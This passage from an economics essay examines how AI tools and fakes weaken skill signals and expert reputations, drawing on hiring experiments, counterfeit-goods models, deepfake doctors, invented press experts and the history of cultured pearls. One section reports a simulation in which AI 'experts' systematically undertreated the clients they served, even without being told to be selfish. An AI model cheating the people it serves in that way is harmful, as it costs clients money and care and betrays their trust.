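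His average squared error is (1 − ρ²)σ_n², where σ_n² is the variance of skill and ρ is the correlation between skill and the quality of the pitch. The error is zero if the pitch reveals skill perfectly (ρ = 1) and σ_n² if it reveals nothing (ρ = 0).

Suppose the variance of skill is 1, the variance of the noise is 1 and the variance of the AI boost is 0.5. Effort drops out because everyone in this model gains equally from a slightly better pitch and so tries equally hard. Let c be the covariance between skill and the boost, which is positive if AI helps skilled people more and negative if it helps unskilled people more. The covariance between skill and the pitch is then 1 + c, and the variance of the pitch is 2.5 + 2c, so ρ² = (1 + c)² / (2.5 + 2c).

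| Case | Covariance of skill and pitch | Variance of pitch | ρ² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI helps the unskilled more (c = −0.3) | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI helps both alike on average (c = 0) | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| AI helps the skilled more (c = 0.6) | 1.6 | 3.7 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

AI makes skill somewhat harder to judge even when it favours neither group, because some people are better than others at getting a good pitch out of it, and the evaluator can't tell that ability apart from skill. In this example, AI has to favour the skilled by a fair margin (c above about 0.21) before the evaluator's error falls below 0.50. If AI improved every pitch by the same amount, the boost would have zero variance and the evaluator could subtract it, so the error wouldn't change. If AI wrote everybody's pitch from scratch, the boost would cancel out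 the differences in skill and the error would rise to 1, as if nobody had sent a pitch.

Whether AI hides or reveals skill therefore has to be measured, and the answer may differ between groups of people.

### Pitches from experts and non-experts

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* measured this directly in experiments run in 2023. The researchers recruited 343 people online to write pitches for either a job or a start-up. Each person wrote about one field where they had experience and one where they had none. Job candidates, for example, applied for posts in both data science and management consulting. They first wrote each pitch on their own and could then rewrite it with ChatGPT. Another 801 people, who had experience of hiring or investing in the field, judged how likely each writer was to have real experience. They knew which pitches came from ChatGPT users.

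ChatGPT raised the evaluators' ratings of the pitches by 4% to 6% and made the ratings more alike. On average, the evaluators thought a writer had a 45% chance of being an expert with or without ChatGPT, but they became worse at telling which writers were experts. Screening errors rose by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. The evaluators also said they would pay 6% to 9% more for costlier evidence, such as a background check on a candidate or market research on a start-up, an increase of about $2 per pitch from about $37.

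The loss of accuracy is small and depends somewhat on how it is measured. The lower figure reflects how unsure the evaluators were, and the higher one reflects how far their estimates were from the truth. The second measure rises clearly only on a logarithmic scale. Without the logarithm, the average squared error went from 0.30 to 0.31, a change too small to tell from chance. An evaluator who answered "50%" for every pitch would have had a lower error, 0.25. The evaluators did give real experts somewhat higher odds than the others, but they were overconfident, and the pitches contained little information about expertise even without ChatGPT.

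Overall, ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more than experts. Cowgill and colleagues estimate the covariance at −0.012, with only weak evidence that it differs from zero. The estimate was −0.034 for writers from English-speaking countries but +0.056 for writers from countries such as France, Mexico, Poland and South Korea, and both clearly differ from zero. On the squared-error measure, ChatGPT made evaluators roughly a sixth less accurate about the first group and roughly a sixth more accurate about the second, but the groups did not clearly differ on the measure of uncertainty.

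One explanation is that a native speaker with no experience of, say, the education business can keep questioning ChatGPT until his pitch sounds right. Someone with weaker English finds this harder unless he has worked in the field and knows its vocabulary. An expert whose weak English had hidden his knowledge could now show it. But this explanation doesn't fit perfectly. It predicts that pitches should improve most where experts gain most, yet ChatGPT improved the pitches of writers from non-English-speaking countries less.

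### Letters to four companies

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran an experiment closer to ordinary hiring than studies of small freelance coding jobs or online volunteers with little at stake. In spring 2024, they gave 137 students at two Dutch universities an hour to write cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A random group could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, the free version at the time), and the rest could not. Two recruiters from the relevant company graded each application without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

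The recruiters graded the ChatGPT group's letters about 0.22 standard deviations higher, though that estimate is uncertain because there were so few students. The weakest letters gained the most. But the recruiters were no more inclined to interview the students in that group. ChatGPT improved the opening and closing paragraphs, while the interview decision depended mostly on how clear the letter was and how well the student explained why they wanted the job. The students asked ChatGPT for help with that explanation as often as with anything else, but the recruiters saw no clear improvement in it. ChatGPT also removed more than a third of the language errors, but it used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

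In a second experiment, 401 recruiters each graded five of these letters. One group knew nothing about ChatGPT's role. Another knew that it had helped with some of the letters and had to guess which. They were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. A third group knew exactly which letters ChatGPT had helped with. They didn't mark those letters down, but they were more interested in interviewing the students who had written without it, especially those with the best letters.

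Recruiters who knew nothing about ChatGPT also preferred the best unaided letters to the best aided ones. This suggests that strong writers could still show their skill in 2024, but the evidence is thin because the experiment used twelve letters and only four counted as the best, two written with ChatGPT and two without. The evidence seems stronger that being known to have written a good letter unaided has some value, and that students had no way to prove they had done so. Abbas Nejad and colleagues also used their estimates to simulate the whole graduate job market. In the simulation, AI-written letters reduced the market's efficiency by up to 0.8%, because companies trusted all letters less and matched people to jobs less well.

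### Why the findings differ

The studies agree that AI makes applications look better and that weak writers usually gain the most. They disagree about how much employers lose, partly because the applications served different purposes. A proposal on Freelancer.com mainly showed that the worker had read the post and thought about it for a minute or two, which an AI tool that reads the post can imitate. The Dutch students had to explain in about 430 words why they wanted a particular job, and GPT-3.5, now a very old model, couldn't supply their reasons. A current model that interviewed the student first might do much better, so employers may no longer have this protection.

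Whether evaluators know who used AI also affects how well polished work signals skill. In the online experiments, ChatGPT made the pitches more alike. On Freelancer.com, the standard deviation of the proposal scores instead rose from 3.0 to 4.6, probably because some workers used AI and others didn't. Despite this greater variation, the proposals could fail as a signal because employers couldn't tell whether a well-tailored one came from an attentive worker or an AI tool.

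In an earlier experiment, in 2021, Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton gave some workers on an online job platform a program that corrected their spelling and grammar. Employers hired these workers more often and were just as satisfied afterwards. Abbas Nejad and colleagues point out that the workers were writing 70-word résumés, that most were not native English speakers, and that employers in 2021 still took good writing at face value. The program also only corrected what people had written. Removing errors that have little to do with the job makes writing a clearer signal of skill, as ChatGPT seems to have done for experts from non-English-speaking countries. Writing the whole text for someone also removes evidence of their skill.

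The last difference is that employers on Freelancer.com also had reviews to go by, which Cui and colleagues think is why the market kept filling jobs as before. They expect more harm where such records are missing, as with first-time job seekers and university applicants. When reports stop setting consultants apart, an established consultant can still point to former clients, but a newcomer of equal skill has to charge less until she builds a record, unless she has other proof, such as a licence or an examination.

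## Fakes that use an expert's own name

An established consultant can rely on her record only while clients can be sure that work sold under her name is hers. AI has made it cheap to put a real expert's name, face or voice on advice she never gave, and to invent experts outright. People who buy this advice may lose money or harm their health. The fakes may also make the real expert's name less valuable, which would give her less reason to work carefully.

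### What keeps an expert honest

Clients usually can't tell before they pay whether an expert will take care. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981) and Carl Shapiro (1983) explained that many sellers take care anyway because their prices are high enough that losing customers would hurt them. Grossman and Shapiro (1986) state this condition in one line in *Counterfeit-Product Trade*, and a small example shows where it comes from.

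An expert sells one report a year at a price p, which clients pay in advance. A careful report costs her c = 100 dollars and a careless one costs c0 = 40. Clients find out within the year which they got, and after a careless report nobody hires her again. The interest rate r is 10%.

If she is always careful, she earns p − 100 this year and every year after. At 10% interest, that stream is worth (1 + r)/r = 11 times one year's profit. If she is careless, she earns p − 40 once. Careful work pays if

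(p − c)(1 + r)/r ≥ p − c0

which rearranges to

p ≥ c + r(c − c0)

With these numbers the price must be at least 106 dollars. At 105, careful work is worth 55 to her and careless work 65, so she cuts corners, and clients who understand this won't pay 105 for a promise of care. The extra 6 dollars, called the reputation premium, equals a year's interest on the 60 dollars she would save by being careless.

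The premium rises if clients are slow to notice careless work. If they took five years, she could sell five careless reports in that time, and the price would have to be about 137 to keep her careful. If clients never find out, as with a pure credence good, no price would keep a purely selfish expert careful.

### When other people can ruin the name

In that example, only the expert can damage her own name. Suppose there is also a chance h each year that outsiders' fakes ruin it, whatever she does. This illustration builds on the standard model and is not a published result.

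A careful expert still earns p − c this year, but she reaches next year with her name intact only with probability 1 − h. A dollar next year is worth 1/(1 + r) today, so each year's expected profit is worth (1 − h)/(1 + r) times the profit of the year before. Adding up all the years gives

(p − c)(1 + r)/(r + h)

A careless expert earns p − c0 and then loses her name anyway, so the fakes make no difference to her. Careful work therefore pays if

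(p − c)(1 + r) ≥ (r + h)(p − c0)

and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ [c(1 + r) − (r + h)c0]/(1 − h)

When h is 20%, the top line is 110 − 12 = 98, and dividing by 0.8 gives 122.5.

| Yearly chance that fakes ruin the name | Lowest price that keeps her careful | Reputation premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 106.0 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 109.5 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 113.3 | 13.3 |
| 20% | 122.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 172.0 | 72.0 |

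The premium rises because the expert has less of a future to protect, so each careful year has to bring her a bigger reward. Careful work itself costs no more than before.

Clients may refuse to pay it. If they will pay at most 115, she stays careful as long as h is no more than 12%. If h is higher, they expect her to cut corners and will pay only what a careless report is worth. Careful reports that cost 100 and are worth 115 then go unsold, though she is as skilled as ever. She would need either a reason other than her name to stay careful, such as liability for mistakes, or a way to prove which work is hers.

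Fakes can also lower what clients will pay. If a careful report is worth 130 to a client and a fake one 40, and he thinks one in five reports under an expert's name is fake, then a report under her name is worth 112 to him on average. He would still buy at 106, but not at 122.5.

A careless expert can also tell an unhappy client that the bad report was a fake. Carelessness saves her c − c0 today but risks her future profits, worth (p − c)/r. If clients hold her responsible with probability q, the premium p − c must be at least r(c − c0)/q to keep her careful. If they believe her excuse half the time, this minimum doubles from 6 to 12.

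The most doubtful assumption is that a fake ruins a name completely and permanently. A doctor who quickly denies a fake video may lose nothing. If clients believed every true denial and no false ones, h would be zero and the price would return to 106.

### Blue jeans with a false label

Grossman and Shapiro's own model, published in a journal in 1988, treats buyers as better informed. In a market for blue jeans, home companies with trademarks can make good jeans, while foreign companies make only basic ones, which they sell either honestly or under a false label. Buyers can't tell good jeans from basic ones in the shop, but they know roughly what share of a brand's jeans is fake, and they share their experiences with friends afterwards. They stop buying a brand only if they hear of more bad pairs than the fakes would explain.

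In this market, fakes don't raise the premium. They take the same share of sales from an honest company as from a cheating one, so the reward for honesty and the temptation to cheat shrink together. The effect on an expert therefore depends on whether clients can tell her failures from those of her imitators. Jeans buyers can do this by asking around, but an employment lawyer's client would find that harder because the case is confidential and unlike anyone else's.

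Counterfeiting does lead trademark owners to change the quality and price of their jeans. Customs officers look for fakes by comparing shipments with a genuine sample, and a crude copy is easier to spot when the original is very good. If better quality makes fakes much easier to catch, companies raise both quality and price. If it makes little difference, they lower both to make copying less profitable. In some cases no combination of price and quality works, and the market for good jeans collapses. Grossman and Shapiro's example is Louis Vuitton, which left the Italian handbag market after intense competition with counterfeiters.

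Producing better written work probably does little to protect experts from fakes, since trained readers preferred fine-tuned AI imitations of novelists to imitations by skilled human writers. Being good at the job probably gives more protection to an adviser who meets clients in person.

The model also assumes that counterfeiters' costs rise as they make more jeans, a limit that AI removes. They stop once the cost of one more pair equals its price times its chance of getting past customs. At a price of $106 and a cost of $40, faking stops being profitable when officers catch about 62% of fakes. If a fake costs $1, they would have to catch about 99%.

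Grossman and Shapiro found that fakes always make the home country and the world worse off when new brands can enter freely. With a fixed number of brands, fakes can do some good, because quality starts out too low and the threat of copying may raise it. The brands' profits can also rise, because worry about counterfeiters stops them from undercutting each other. This seems unlikely with experts unless fakes of the best ones are easier to detect.

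### Doctors in videos they never made

In August 2025 a colleague emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. Someone had altered footage of one of his conference talks so that he seemed to describe "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom of menopause, and recommend a probiotic from a company called Wellness Nest. According to *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, TikTok first told the university that it had found no violation. After he and his children complained, TikTok limited the videos' reach. It banned the account only after Full Fact contacted it on 24 September, by which time the video had more than 365,000 views.

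The same account had posted eight videos of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England. Wellness Nest pays people who refer customers through links, but it told Full Fact that it had no connection to the accounts.

Taylor-Robinson doesn't sell menopause advice, so the fake took no business from him. It took up his time, worried him and almost fooled a friend's wife. Any money lost came from viewers, one of whom commented, "It sounds good to try these but expensive." Full Fact's figures are for views, and most viewers presumably bought nothing.

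Other investigations suggest that such videos are common. The paper *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites the security company Bitdefender, which found over 1,000 deepfake health videos for more than 40 supplements on Meta's platforms between March and May 2024. In February 2026 the non-profit Science Feedback found, within hours, 18 TikTok accounts with AI-generated doctors, some with videos that reached 14 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*. Some of these accounts had copied the faces of real physicians. Because the investigators were looking for fakes, their counts don't measure what share of all health videos is fake.

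Canadian physicians also warned in September 2026 that deepfake doctor ads take patients' money, endanger their health and erode public trust, and that there is still no clear way to get the videos removed (Pelley, 2026, *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing*). The American Medical Association wants laws that would make platforms act faster, according to Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026).

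This is close to the case of h in the example, because the doctors could not have prevented it. But most of them draw salaries from hospitals or universities, so a damaged name doesn't cut their income the way it would cut a consultant's. The theory applies more directly to doctors who earn money from their own books, podcasts or clinics. Full Fact notes that doctors who have appeared on popular health podcasts are obvious targets.

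Sometimes nobody intends to impersonate the expert. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a media researcher describes how a European journalist apologised for publishing quotes that AI had made up, some of them attributed to the researcher.

### Experts who don't exist

A fake built on an invented expert, instead of a real expert's name, depends on the trust people place in a title such as "Dr" or in the newspaper that quotes the expert.

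*From Doctors to Healers* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, lists 232 Facebook accounts that post AI-generated health advice. They have 81.5 million followers in total, though many people must follow more than one. Thirty-seven pose as doctors, with names such as "Dr Rafael Vega" and "Mr Doctor". One "doctor" claimed in a video that four fruits starve cancer cells, and offered an e-book to anyone who commented "NATURAL". Two accounts sent people to a supplement that cost €29.59 on Amazon.

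People who invent experts for the press usually want links to a shop's website instead. Search engines rank a shop higher when respected newspapers link to it, so marketing agencies supply free expert comment in the hope of a link. Press Gazette, a trade magazine for British journalists, reported in April 2025 that Barbara Santini, one of the country's most quoted psychologists, did not exist. *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (Waugh, 2025) reports that her main online presence was on profiles connected with a sex-toy website and sellers of cannabis products. Someone using Santini's name threatened to sue Press Gazette over the damage to her reputation.

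By January 2026, Press Gazette had listed more than 50 apparently invented experts who had appeared in the British press more than 1,000 times in total (Waugh 2026, *Named*). One of them, a gardener called Fiona Jenkins, appeared 170 times in three years (Ponsford 2026, *Press Gazette Reality Wars investigation recognised by Paul Foot Awards*). In September 2026, the magazine could find no proof that Dr Eleni Nicolaou existed. Outlets including Forbes and Vice had quoted her as an art therapist more than 30 times in recent months, and every profile of her led back to a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits (Waugh 2026, *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*).

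*Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026) gives a rough rate, based on 250 articles that quoted experts in five British newspapers. In 24 of them, nearly one in ten, the expert didn't exist, couldn't be traced or wasn't named. The rate for the press as a whole is probably lower, because the study chose newspapers that had already published fakes, and an expert who is hard to find online may still be real. Press Gazette has since taken one person off its list of questionable experts after her company objected. It also has an interest in the problem, since it now offers publishers a tool for catching fakes (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*).

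Readers got worthless or doubtful advice, and the newspapers that printed it lost credibility. Much of the work of checking falls on people who did nothing wrong. Pressflow, a service that connects journalists with experts, rejected 25 of 37 people who signed up in one surge. Qwoted, a similar American service, has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and supposed experts, some of them real people commenting outside their field (Waugh (2026), *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*). Yahoo News now makes its writers fill in a form with LinkedIn and website links for each new interviewee. An able newcomer with no website may fail this check, which a well-known psychologist passes in a minute.

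The same pattern appears in books on a smaller scale. *Meet Elias Thorne, top 50 oncology author*, a 2026 blog post by the software developer Daniel May, describes an Amazon author whose titles include a handbook of alternative cancer treatments, a guide to YouTube's algorithm, a book on Greek mythology and a thriller. May concludes that no human wrote them all. AI models often use the name, and when May asked eight of them for a short story, two wrote about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. The handbook ranked 18th in Oncology Nursing, and its 55 reviews averaged 4.4 stars. Its overall rank among books was about 2.7 million, so it probably sold few copies, but a fake can easily look established in such a small category. The handbook puts cancer patients at risk if they find it while searching for help.

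May expects reputations built before AI could imitate experts to become more valuable, because they are hard to fake later. That fits what happened on Freelancer.com, where employers gave past reviews more weight once AI could write good proposals.

Some invented experts may give decent advice. The company behind Jessie Chambers, a much-quoted travel writer, admitted that she wasn't real but said that her comments drew on its staff's experience. Silva (2020), in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, proves that under some conditions a fake expert can keep up the pretence forever, even if clients are rational and can see how all her past advice turned out. In one example, each client's best choice depends on two clues, one that he holds and one that the previous client held. Either clue alone is useless, but a fake expert who hears from every client can combine them and be right three times in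 four, exactly as often as the true expert, so her record doesn't expose her. An AI service that learns from thousands of clients' questions could do something similar under an invented name. Its clients would be wrong about who was advising them, but the advice would be no worse.

### Buyers who keep coming back to a cheat

Reputation deters an expert from cheating only if clients leave when she cheats. In the 16-round AI markets that Erlei and Meub simulated, clients often stayed. Each market had four experts and four clients. In some markets, each expert kept the same label throughout, so a client whose big problem had gone uncured could avoid that expert next time. There were no public reviews, so clients saw only their own history.

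Experts told to maximise their own payoff gave the cheap treatment to practically every client with a big problem, whether or not they had lasting labels. With labels, the four clients together earned about 55 dollars over the 16 rounds, compared with 160 when experts were anonymous. They would have earned 102 if they had all stayed away. Experts with no instructions about their goals undertreated 87% of big problems when they had labels, down from nearly all without them, and the clients' earnings rose from 103 to 184 dollars.

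Erlei and Meub explain that the AI clients looked mainly at prices, so a low enough price won them back even after an expert had cheated them. This removes the reputation premium, because a cheat keeps her customers and an honest expert can't charge more. In the formula, q is close to zero when clients hardly ever leave a cheat, so the premium needed to keep her careful becomes very large.

People playing the same game in an earlier experiment by Dulleck and colleagues made somewhat better use of names. When clients could recognise the experts, overcharging fell from 79% to 62% and undertreatment from 73% to 64%. The average price rose from 5.35 to 5.80, so clients seem to have paid a little more to deal with someone they could recognise.

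These markets made it harder for reputation to work, because everyone knew that the game would end after round 16. A selfish expert has no reason to protect her name in the last round, so clients expect to be cheated then. That leaves her no reason to protect it in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Real careers have no fixed last round. The clients also ran on a model that is now about a year old, and they had no instruction to drop an expert who cheated them. Anyone who sends an AI agent to hire an expert could add that instruction, but it would help only if the agent can find out afterwards that the work was bad.

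## Copies that buyers know are copies: shoes, pearls and diamonds

Many people knowingly buy copies. A tourist who pays 25 dollars for a copy of a famous watch at a market stall isn't fooled, and neither is someone who asks a chatbot to answer as a well-known investor would. Open copies don't lead clients to blame an expert for bad work she never did, as deceptive fakes can. They may still take her customers or make her name less exclusive, or they may bring her customers who would otherwise never have heard of her. Luxury goods offer decades of evidence on all of these effects.

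### Why anyone buys a fake watch

Fake watches are usually much worse than the originals, so they compete with plain cheap watches. But a plain watch costs less to make, because its maker doesn't have to copy a design or risk losing the goods to customs officers. Grossman and Shapiro (1986), in *Foreign Counterfeiting of Status Goods*, asked why fakes sell at all, and concluded that buyers must be paying for the label. A fake watch deceives only the people who see it on the buyer's wrist.

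The 1988 paper assumes that a label loses prestige as more people wear it, whether their watches are real or fake. An open copy therefore helps some people by selling prestige without the quality to those who would never pay for both. It hurts others by making the label less exclusive for everyone who wears it.

Let p be the price of an original, q the price of a copy and a the price of a plain watch. Line up the buyers from the keenest to the least keen. Buyer y would pay V(y) extra for the quality of an original, and S(x, y) for the prestige of a label that x people wear. If z people buy originals, the last of them must be indifferent between an original and a copy, so

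p = V(z) + q

The last person to buy a copy must be indifferent between it and a plain watch, so

S(x, x) = q − a

The second equation doesn't contain the number of originals. Counterfeiters keep adding copies until the last buyer values the label's prestige at only the extra cost of a copy. If the maker sells fewer watches to keep the label exclusive, counterfeiters sell more copies to make up the difference, so the maker no longer controls the label's prestige.

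An invented example shows who gains and who loses. A hundred people each want one watch. Buyer y would pay 100 − y dollars extra for quality and 60 − 0.5x − 0.25y dollars for prestige. A plain watch costs 10 dollars, and an original costs 65 to make. A copy costs 20 to make, but officers destroy one in five, so counterfeiters must charge 25 dollars for each one they sell to break even. The maker of the original chooses the output that maximizes its profit.

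| Dollars, except for numbers sold | No copies | Open copies |
|---|---|---|
| Originals sold | 30 | 30 |
| Copies sold | 0 | 30 |
| Price of an original | 117.50 | 95 |
| Maker's profit | 1,575 | 900 |
| Gain to buyers of originals, compared with a plain watch | 562.50 | 787.50 |
| Gain to buyers of copies, compared with a plain watch | 0 | 112.50 |
| Total | 2,137.50 | 1,800 |

The maker sells as many watches as before but has to cut the price. People who buy originals each lose 15 dollars' worth of prestige but pay 22.50 less, so they are 7.50 dollars better off. Anyone who bought an original before the copies arrived loses the same prestige and gets no price cut. The total falls here because the prestige that owners lose is worth more than what buyers of copies gain, but Grossman and Shapiro find that with other numbers it could rise. They find that stricter enforcement can also raise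 or lower the total, because buyers of copies end up paying for the ones that officers destroy.

Their calculation leaves out the people who mistake a copy for an original. Someone fooled by a stranger's fake watch loses very little, but mistaken beliefs about expert advice can be expensive. Suppose a founder tells investors that a famous scientist helped with his plan, when he had only questioned a chatbot that imitates her. The founder knows he used a copy, but the investors don't, and they may lose their money.

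### Fake shoes as advertising

In the mid-1990s, after a run of accidents involving substandard food, drugs, gas and other products, the Chinese agency that polices product quality concentrated on those sectors and cut footwear's share of its resources from about 11% to 2%. Before 1995 the typical shoe brand had no recorded counterfeits, and afterwards the average was 857,100 pairs a year. *Counterfeiters* (Qian, 2011) treats this change as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside researchers' control that affects some firms more than others for reasons unrelated to what is being studied, and uses data on 31 brands from 1993 to 2004.

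Counterfeiters prefer brands that already sell well, so comparing copied brands with uncopied ones would mislead. Qian instead used each company's relationship with the agency, which affected how much it was copied but should not have affected its sales directly. After the agency cut back its monitoring of footwear, companies on good terms with officials got more help against fakes. Qian measured a company's relationship with the agency by the number of working days it had waited for a standard quality certificate. Companies that had waited longer were copied more after 1995, but the wait was almost unrelated to their size, sales or product quality. The method would give wrong results if well-connected companies also received other favours after 1995 that helped them sell shoes.

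Each company sorted its shoes into three tiers, with average prices of about 17, 27 and 43 dollars. Qian estimates that the arrival of counterfeits raised sales of existing high-end lines by 63%, cut sales of low-end lines by 53%, and had no clear effect on medium lines. The counterfeiters imitated all three tiers with similarly poor materials, so the fakes were close substitutes for cheap shoes and bad substitutes for expensive ones. The fakes also gave the brand free advertising because more people wore it.

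The pattern of gains supports the advertising explanation. Copying roughly doubled high-end sales for brands that lacked official "well-known" status, but raised them by only about a quarter for brands that had it. High-end dress shoes and women's high boots gained more than plainer shoes, and shoes for young people gained more than shoes for older people. In other work that Qian cites, some Chinese consumers said they had first learned of their favourite brands from counterfeits. A study by Renée Gosline found that more than 40% of people who bought fake designer handbags later bought the real thing. None of this evidence directly measures how many shoe buyers moved from fakes to originals.

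The brands did not necessarily gain overall, either. Before the fakes arrived, high-end lines made up 13.9% of sales and low-end lines 32.1%. Qian's estimates imply that copying led to a high-end gain of about 7% of a brand's earlier sales revenue and a low-end loss of about 17%. Companies recovered some of the loss with new, mostly better lines. The high-end gain was largest straight after the fakes appeared and faded within several years, while the losses lasted longer. Qian suggests that some people may eventually have blamed the brand for the poor quality of the copies.

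Many experts also sell at several prices. An executive coach might offer a book, a group course and personal sessions. If the shoe results carry over, a cheap AI copy under her name would hurt the book and the course but bring new clients to the sessions, especially if few people had heard of her. The comparison is loose, though, because Qian's data don't show which buyers knew that their shoes were fake, and some of the advertising may have come from people who thought they owned the real thing.

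### Better leather, same soles

Companies can respond to copies by improving their products, but copying may change which improvements are worth making. *Untangling Searchable and Experiential Quality Responses to Counterfeits* (Qian, Gong and Chen, 2013) separates quality that buyers can see before they pay, such as a shoe's leather, from quality they discover through use, such as its cushioning.

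In their model, a brand chooses both kinds of quality, and counterfeiters then decide what to copy. Many counterfeiters compete, so copies sell at cost, and the brand can charge extra only for what the copies lack. When buyers know which shoes are copies, research into cushioning is unprofitable because counterfeiters can use the results for free. Improving the look is profitable only if the better look costs counterfeiters more than it costs the brand, for example because they can't import fine leather. If they can match the look as cheaply as the brand can, the brand and the counterfeiters both choose the lowest quality of each kind.

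Deceptive copies push the brand further in the same direction. The brand tolerates a few, but once they fool enough people, it raises its visible quality until counterfeiters can no longer keep up. Improvements in how the product performs in use remain small, since many buyers can't detect them in the shop.

The Chinese shoe catalogues fit this prediction. After counterfeiters arrived, leather shoes got finer surfaces and sides and more elegant designs. Their average function score, which adds up features such as softness, warmth and grip, went from 6.06 to 6.08, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Sports shoes also got better materials while their function score stayed at 12. These are before-and-after comparisons in a fast-growing economy, so customers might have wanted finer leather even without counterfeiting. The function scores also count only features listed in the catalogues,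 so they could miss an improvement in comfort.

Whether this response benefits buyers depends on what they want from the product. People enjoy a more beautiful shoe, but patients get no medical benefit from the distinctive pill shapes and colours that Abbott and Pfizer have used to defeat counterfeiters.

The prediction is discouraging for experts. An adviser has no cost advantage in trying to stand out with better-looking reports, because AI produces attractive ones at almost no cost. If she improves her methods and publishes them, she helps the copiers as well. The model suggests that she should improve only what others can't reproduce cheaply, which might include work from private records or advice that she gives in person.

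### Cultured pearls

Fake shoes and watches are worse than the originals, so some buyers have a reason to pay more for the real thing. But cultured pearls were legal copies nearly identical in quality to natural pearls. A natural pearl forms when something gets into an oyster by accident and the oyster coats it with nacre, the shiny material that lines its shell. To grow a cultured pearl, a farmer inserts a bead and a piece of tissue from another oyster, and the tissue coats the bead with nacre. According to Nagai's *A History of the Cultured Pearl Industry* (2013), the Japanese entrepreneur Kokichi Mikimoto grew his first half-pearls in 1893 and began selling round cultured pearls in Europe in 1919, starting in London.

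Pearl traders disagreed about whether anyone could tell cultured pearls from natural ones. In May 1921 the gem section of the London Chamber of Commerce declared that cultured pearls were easy to distinguish and comparatively worthless (Hawera & Normanby Star's *An Explanation Given* (1921)). The Daily Mail's experts admitted that only an X-ray or breaking the pearl could tell them apart, according to New Zealand Times' *A Rare Puzzle* (1921). Two prominent dealers had each paid £20,000 for parcels of cultured pearls, and fashionable women flocked to jewellers in London's West End to ask whether their own pearls were real (New Zealand Times' *Cultured Pearls* (1921)). The Chamber had an interest in reassuring these customers. An article in Nature that year reported that some experienced merchants had taken cultured pearls for natural ones, according to a Gemological Institute of America (GIA)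 reading list.

In Paris, then the centre of the pearl trade, a French trade association went to court to prove that cultured pearls were fakes. Zoologists testified that cultured and natural pearls formed in the same way and had the same structure. In 1924 the court ruled, in Nagai's translation, that "Cultured pearls do not differ from natural pearls at all." Time reported during the Depression that Mikimoto liked to quote the ruling from memory as permission to sell his pearls without stating their origin, but that his branches in Paris, London and New York labelled them as cultured and charged much less for them. But Federman (2023) writes in *Oriental Pearl*, a trade profile first published in 1992, that many cultured pearls were sold as natural until natural-pearl dealers won a court fight over labelling in the late 1920s.

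Gem laboratories opened in London in 1925 and Paris in 1929, largely to distinguish cultured from natural pearls, and X-rays were one of their main tools. Their tests made it possible to check whether pearls were labeled honestly, but neither the tests nor the labels restored the old market. Maurice Shire, a New York dealer, told Federman, "The confused public greeted the outcome with indifference."

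The price of natural pearls crashed in 1930. Federman says it fell 85% overnight but gives no source for the figure. He takes his explanation of the crash from the memoirs of the Paris dealer Leonard Rosenthal. Dealers bought pearls with borrowed money, and the Bank of France discovered it had lent several times against the same pearls as they passed from one dealer to another. Early in 1930 the banks stopped lending to pearl dealers, and banks in London and New York followed.

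This timing suggests that the Depression and bad credit were the trigger. In 1925, six years after Mikimoto's pearls reached London, demand for natural pearls was still rising while the supply shrank (L'École Van Cleef & Arpels' *1925*). Most of the growth in copies came later, as Japanese farms' output rose from a little over a million pearls in 1931 to 11 million a year within seven years (Shor 2007, *From Single Source to Global Free Market*). The slump hurt the copies too. Time reported that Mikimoto shovelled 720,000 of his own pearls into a furnace to raise prices, and dealers said prices then rose by about 30%.

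But the Depression can't easily explain why natural pearls stayed cheap after it ended. In 1957 a New York auction house sold two necklaces that had once been traded for the building that became Cartier's Fifth Avenue headquarters. They sold for $181,000 according to Time, or $165,000 according to Doyle's *Mrs. Plant's Pearls*, which puts their original price at $1.5 million. At either sale price, they had lost nearly nine-tenths of their value.

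The supply of natural pearls had meanwhile collapsed, which should have raised prices. Aqil (2018), in *Pearl Industry in the UAE Region in 1869-1938*, puts pearl exports from the Arabian Gulf at £2 million in 1912/13 and £62,000 in 1946, and attributes the fall to overfishing as well as the Depression and Japanese competition. If natural pearls became both scarcer and less valuable, demand for them must have fallen. Buyers still wanted pearls, since cultured necklaces were a staple of American and European jewellery by the middle of the century. The most likely explanation is that most buyers had accepted the copy, which cost as little as a tenth of the price of a Gulf pearl, according to Qatar Digital Library's *Divers are a Pearl's Best Friend*.

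Divers bore much of the damage. In 1928 the British adviser to Bahrain's government wrote that the prosperity and "almost the very existence" of the country depended on pearls, and about 15,000 men from Bahrain worked as divers (Qatar Digital Library's *Bahrain's Economy*). Aqil estimates that 90% of divers in the region that is now the United Arab Emirates owed money to their captains in the 1920s. When the trade shrank, they had to look for casual work. They were as good at diving as before, but farmers had found another way to produce pearls, without copying the divers' skill. This is closer to what a general AI model does to a tax adviser than to what a counterfeiter does to Louis Vuitton.

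### Laboratory-grown diamonds

Laboratory-grown diamonds are a more recent copy of this kind. They are made of the same carbon crystal as mined diamonds, but a machine grows them in weeks. Gem laboratories can tell the two apart with instruments, and reputable jewellers disclose which they are selling, so most buyers have known what they were getting.

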